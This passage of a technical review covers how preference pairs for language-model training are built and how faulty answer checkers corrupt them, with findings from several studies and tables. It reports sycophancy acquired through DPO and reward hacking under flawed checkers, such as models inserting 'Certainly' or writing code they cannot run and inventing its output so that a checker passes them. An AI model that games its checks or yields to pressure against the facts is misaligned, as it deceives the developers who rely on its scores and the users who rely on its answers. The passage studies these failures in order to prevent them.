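*Olmo 3* (2025) built its pairs by delta learning, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones for 200,000 prompts. Many of the prompts were maths and coding problems, but the pairs were labelled by model size rather than by the checkers used in the supervised and reinforcement-learning stages. More supervised training on Qwen3-32B's responses had made the model worse, but training it to prefer them to Qwen3-0.6B's responses improved several scores.

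However, when a pair is labelled by who wrote each response, it teaches every consistent difference between the two writers, including unwanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, whose DPO data included similar pairs. The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

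The data contained no examples of this behaviour. But Qwen3-32B gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model learned this difference from ordinary responses. The rate was 35% when Blank and colleagues trained on only the delta-learning pairs, and it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. KTO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

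This risk should be lower when the same model generates both the correct and the incorrect answer. Blank and colleagues did not test such pairs, and correct answers could still differ from incorrect ones in some consistent way, such as length.

In 2026, some developers used pairs mainly where no checker exists. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety, with labels from a reward model or from people. In the safety pairs, the team used refusals written by the model itself as the preferred answers, because training towards refusals written by people made the model refuse too often and lose other skills.

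Checked pairs appear in more specialised systems. The KwaiSQL team turned to DPO after GRPO stalled, the reverse of the order in Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) applies DPO to formal reasoning that a solver can check, and compares it with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. At 4 billion parameters, the two versions solved almost the same problems at least once. Both solved 7,213, while 25 were solved only with DPO and 8 only with supervised fine-tuning. DPO's advantage was mostly that it solved problems more reliably. At 27 billion parameters, it raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 points over supervised fine-tuning, and the share of problems solved in all four attempts by 1.2 points.

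## What happens when the checker is wrong?

Checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. They can also accept a right answer that the model reached by bad reasoning, and the answer key may contain errors. Much of the evidence on these errors comes from reinforcement learning, where the checker's verdict is the reward. The same checkers make the same errors when they label preference pairs, but the effects on training can differ.

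### Four kinds of error

Some numeric checkers accept wrong answers because they allow a small relative error to cover rounding. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested one with a tolerance of one part in 10,000. When the correct answer was below 10,000, the checker rejected every answer that was off by one. From 10,000 upwards it accepted all of them, so it marked 10,001 as correct when the answer was 10,000. AI judges can be far more lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

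Checkers often reject correct answers because of how the model wrote them. If the answer key contains 1/2, a script that compares text will reject 0.5. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct.

Bad reasoning can lead to a right answer by luck. A model that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 32 hard questions. The reasoning was unsound in 13.8% of GPT-5's correct answers and 48% of o4-mini's. The researchers chose these questions because a weaker model's reasoning was unsound every time it answered them correctly, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

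Answer keys can contain many errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) hand-checked 600 training examples from the database benchmark BIRD and corrected 372 (62%). A key can also be incomplete. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show a maths problem that asks for two numbers but whose key gives only one.

### How many accepted answers are false?

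Even a small false-positive rate can spoil many pairs if the problems are hard. Let c be the share of responses that are right, and f the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right response, then

false share of accepted responses = (1 − c) · f / ( c + (1 − c) · f )

Suppose a checker accepts every right response and has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning it also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. If half of 1,000 responses are right, it accepts 500 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of the accepted responses are wrong. If only 5% of the 1,000 are right, it accepts 50 right ones and about 48 wrong ones, so about 49% of the accepted responses are wrong.

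| Share of responses that are right | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 48.7% | 82.6% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 83.2% | 96.1% |

The last column roughly fits a multiple-choice question with four options, if the model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer.

Taking more samples per problem brings harder problems into the dataset, though it doesn't change the share of chosen responses that are wrong for any one problem. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the other half, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong responses. Going from two samples per problem to 16 raises the share of hard problems that yield a pair from 18% to 81%. If each usable problem contributes one pair, the share of chosen responses that are wrong rises from 16%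 to 24%.

Rao and colleagues tested this effect on maths problems. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a script accepted those whose final answer matched the answer key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then judged 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two AI judges assessed larger samples.

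| Attempts needed | False, according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the rise to 49% is too large to be. Only one person judged each solution, so we can't tell how often the judges would have agreed. The AI judges were also told to count unsound reasoning as a failure. If the human judges used the same standard, many of these false positives probably had right answers but unsound reasoning.

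The AI judges showed the same trend but flagged far fewer solutions. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a larger share of correct answers came from unsound solutions on harder problems, and that GPT-4o was poor at detecting these solutions.

### What an error does to a pair

If the chosen response is a false positive and the rejected response is wrong, both responses in the pair are wrong. The order is reversed only if the chosen response is a false positive and the rejected response is also a false negative. The table shows how often each case occurs with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, assuming errors on the two responses are independent.

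| Chosen over rejected | 5% of responses right | 50% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over wrong | 48.4% | 85.7% | 33.2% |
| Wrong over wrong | 51.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Right over right | 0.3% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| Wrong over right | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

On hard problems, most bad pairs contain two wrong responses. Training on them may teach the model to guess, or to write whatever the checker wrongly accepts. On easy problems, most bad pairs contain two right responses, and the model may only learn to avoid a format that the checker can't parse. Two right solutions can also be very similar, which increases the risk of likelihood displacement.

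Conservative and robust DPO correct for reversed pairs, but these are rare in every column. Swapping the responses in a wrong-over-wrong pair gives another wrong-over-wrong pair.

A wrong answer key is an exception, because it causes both errors at once. In the problem about Ana's change, the right answer is 8 and a slip in the addition gives 6. Suppose the key says 6, and 60% of the responses are right, 10% make the slip and 30% make other mistakes. Only the responses with the slip pass. Two-thirds of the rejected responses are right, so two-thirds of this problem's pairs are reversed. If no response gives 6, the problem yields no pairs and does no harm. A key error therefore does the most harm when it matches a mistake that the model often makes.

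### PACE

Rao and colleagues propose taking few samples and repairing failed attempts. Their method is called PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration):

1. The model writes two solutions to a problem.
2. If one passes and the other fails, they form an ordinary pair. If both pass, PACE skips the problem.
3. If both fail, the model receives a failed attempt and the correct final answer, and writes a corrected solution.
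4. A script removes the final answer from the corrected solution, and the model has to complete it again from the remaining steps. If it reaches the right answer, the corrected solution becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the failed attempt that was more probable under the model.

Step 4 guards against reasoning invented to reach a known answer, but passing this test doesn't prove the reasoning is sound. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that some corrected solutions still contain minor logical errors.

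The experiment compared PACE with ordinary DPO using 2 to 16 samples per problem. Each method ran for four rounds, with 40,000 problems per round. The table gives the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Model | Before training | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 21.1 ± 0.8 | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 20.7 ± 0.3 | 22.2 ± 0.5 |
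| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 57.3 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 57.5 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 56.7 ± 0.4 | 56.5 ± 0.2 | 56.9 ± 0.0 | 56.9 ± 0.2 | 57.6 ± 0.7 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Going from 2 samples to 16 lowered Llama's accuracy by a point but raised Qwen3-4B's by about the same amount. PACE's clearest advantage is speed. On Qwen3-4B, it took about a fifth as long per problem as DPO with 16 samples. DPO with 2 samples was about as fast as PACE and scored 0.5 to 0.9 points lower.

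Other results weaken the case against large samples. When Llama was trained on 5,000 pairs with each method, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% for all four sample sizes, and 21.9% for PACE. If the extra false positives did much harm, 16 samples should have given lower accuracy than two. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with its reasoning mode off, DPO with 16 samples scored 36.3% and PACE scored 34.1%. Rao and colleagues therefore give stronger evidence that hard problems produce false positives than that these false positives lower accuracy.

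Checking the corrected solutions seems to matter. Without this check (step 4), Llama's accuracy fell from 22.2% to 21.0%, slightly below DPO with two samples and no corrections. When the model received the correct answer but not its failed attempt, accuracy was 18.0%, almost the same as before training.

### Corrupting a fifth of the answer key

In a further test on Llama, Rao and colleagues introduced errors into the answer key by replacing 20% of the answers with 0, which would reverse some pairs. The last column gives the share of corrupted problems for which the method found a response matching the false answer.

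| Method | Clean key, round 4 | Corrupted key, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | False answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 samples | 21.7% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| DPO, 16 samples | 20.7% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| PACE | 22.2% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

As expected, more samples gave the model more chances to match a false answer. But DPO with two samples, which matched the fewest false answers, lost the most accuracy (9 points), while DPO with 16 samples, which matched the most, lost only 1.6 points. Rao and colleagues attribute the 9-point loss to a shortage of pairs. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the corrupted key left 3,722 pairs, only 12% fewer than the clean one. PACE finished 1.3 points ahead of DPO with 16 samples, but the researchers report no spread for this test.

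### Delay, plateau or collapse

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if it depends on some other feature, such as a particular word. A model can learn to trigger only systematic errors, for example by producing a word that the checker wrongly rewards.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to a perfect checker. They used a variant of GRPO to train models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives accuracy with one attempt per problem.

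| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right responses in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
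| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B had not caught up by the end. The models also learned to avoid the format the checker rejected. When the checker rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the model opened with that word and then usually solved the sum correctly. Soon almost every response passed, right or wrong, so the model learned nothing more from the reward and its accuracy stopped rising. When "python" triggered them, the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output, and its accuracy collapsed.

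Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to responses containing the trigger. If this average is positive, the trigger tends to appear in good responses, and training plateaus. If it is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training collapses. A rare trigger with a negative average usually fades.

The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so the checker's flaw involving that word had no effect on it.

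When training would otherwise have plateaued, using the perfect checker for one step in every ten meant that progress was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

### From reinforcement learning to pairs

These experiments did not train on preference pairs, but similar flaws could affect such pairs. Suppose 10% of responses contain a trigger that makes the checker accept them, and 20% of the other responses are right. The trigger then appears in 36% of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones, a consistent difference that DPO could easily learn.

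With a fixed dataset, training can't expose new flaws in the checker, so the damage is limited to triggers already in the data. If the model writes new responses each round, a trigger can become more common with each round. Once every response contains it, every response passes, and no pairs can be built because there are no failing responses.

GRPO gives the most weight to an accepted response when it is the only one accepted in its group, which is also when it is most likely to have been accepted wrongly. DPO doesn't add this weight, but if the developer builds ten pairs per problem, as Pang and colleagues did, the only accepted response can appear in all ten, even if it was accepted wrongly.

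### Why some wrong labels do little harm

Gupta and Joshi describe a reinforcement learning experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Zhu and Kang, however, found that wrong answer keys did substantial harm in reinforcement learning.

One study re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to train on only wrong answers, and found that 16.4% of these answers were right. After these were removed, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower with training on the remaining wrong answers than with training on correct ones, and about the same as with rewarding any response in the required format. With 10% wrong answers, the average loss over several benchmarks was 1.5 points. When half of the answers were wrong, changes to GRPO, including corrections for noisy rewards,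 did not recover the loss.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Training updates the same parameters for every problem, so wrong labels are harmful when many push the model in the same direction. The paper's measurements suggest that a pretrained model's mistakes differ from problem to problem and largely cancel out. If every label is wrong, the model therefore learns little except the format, as Zhu and Kang observed. If a tenth are wrong, the correct labels still outweigh them. The paper's training runs used only one model.

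The same argument should apply to DPO, which also averages its updates over many problems. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* warns that errors can accumulate when training revisits the same prompts, and offline DPO often goes through a fixed dataset more than once.

### Checkers whose rejections are more reliable

A program that fails a valid test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this asymmetry for public programming tests, checks on logic puzzles and a model that looks for errors in its own maths solutions. Between 96% and 100% of rejections were right, but 20% to 78% of accepted responses were wrong.

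Their method, NOPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that trains only on rejected responses:

loss for a rejected response = (2 / β) · log( 1 + e^(β · log-ratio) )

This is the DPO loss without the chosen response, multiplied by 2/β. As the rejected response becomes less probable, the loss lowers its probability less strongly. The method also multiplies the loss by the share of responses in the group that passed, so a group in which every response failed has no effect.

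The table compares NOPO with GRPO on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. It shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO did much better than GRPO with many attempts, but GRPO did better with a single attempt, even though about a fifth of the responses that the tests accepted before training were wrong. Accepted responses evidently still helped the model get the answer right first time, which is a reason to keep the chosen half of a pair. However, this result is little evidence about checkers whose acceptances are mostly wrong.

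### Checks to run before training

The developer can first test the checker on its own answer key. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so every rejection was an error and nobody had to label anything. Four widely used checkers or checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the errors, which should be easy to fix.

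Another of the four checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers but accepted all the others. If a script records a crash or a timeout as a rejection, right answers end up among the rejected responses. It's safer to leave answers that got no verdict out of the pairs.

The checker also needs to be tested on answers known to be wrong. Ray (2026, *Before the Model Learns the Bug*) generated responses designed to fool simple checkers. A maths checker that accepted the right number anywhere in the text let through 83% of the wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a stricter numerical comparison rejected the rest. For code, 55% of wrong programs passed when the checker accepted printed text as evidence. Requiring the function to return the right value cut this to 26%, and hidden tests caught the rest. Ray also recommends reporting how many responses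 the checker accepts and how many it can read, because a checker can avoid false positives by rejecting nearly everything.

To find errors in the answer key, the developer can have a strong model solve the problems again. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one solution per question confirmed about 80% of the key, and four more attempts at each remaining question confirmed another 8%. The last 12% of questions may have wrong keys or may just be hard, so discarding them removes some useful problems. On multiple-choice questions, a match is weak evidence that the key is right, since four random guesses among four options include any given answer 68% of the time.

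People should also read separate samples of the accepted responses for different pass rates, because most false positives come from hard problems. A sample of 100 gives an estimate of the share of false positives to within about 10 percentage points. If that share is high for problems with low pass rates, the developer can drop those problems or check the reasoning as well as the answer.

Words, formats or lengths that appear mostly in the chosen responses, or mostly in the rejected ones, may reveal a trigger. The model can learn new triggers, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the checker's error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. A more trusted checker can provide the correct labels for a small sample.

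Finally, an improvement over the starting model doesn't show that the labels are right. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) therefore compares models trained on different datasets. A developer can do the same on a small scale by training one model on the original pairs and another on an equal number of cleaned pairs.
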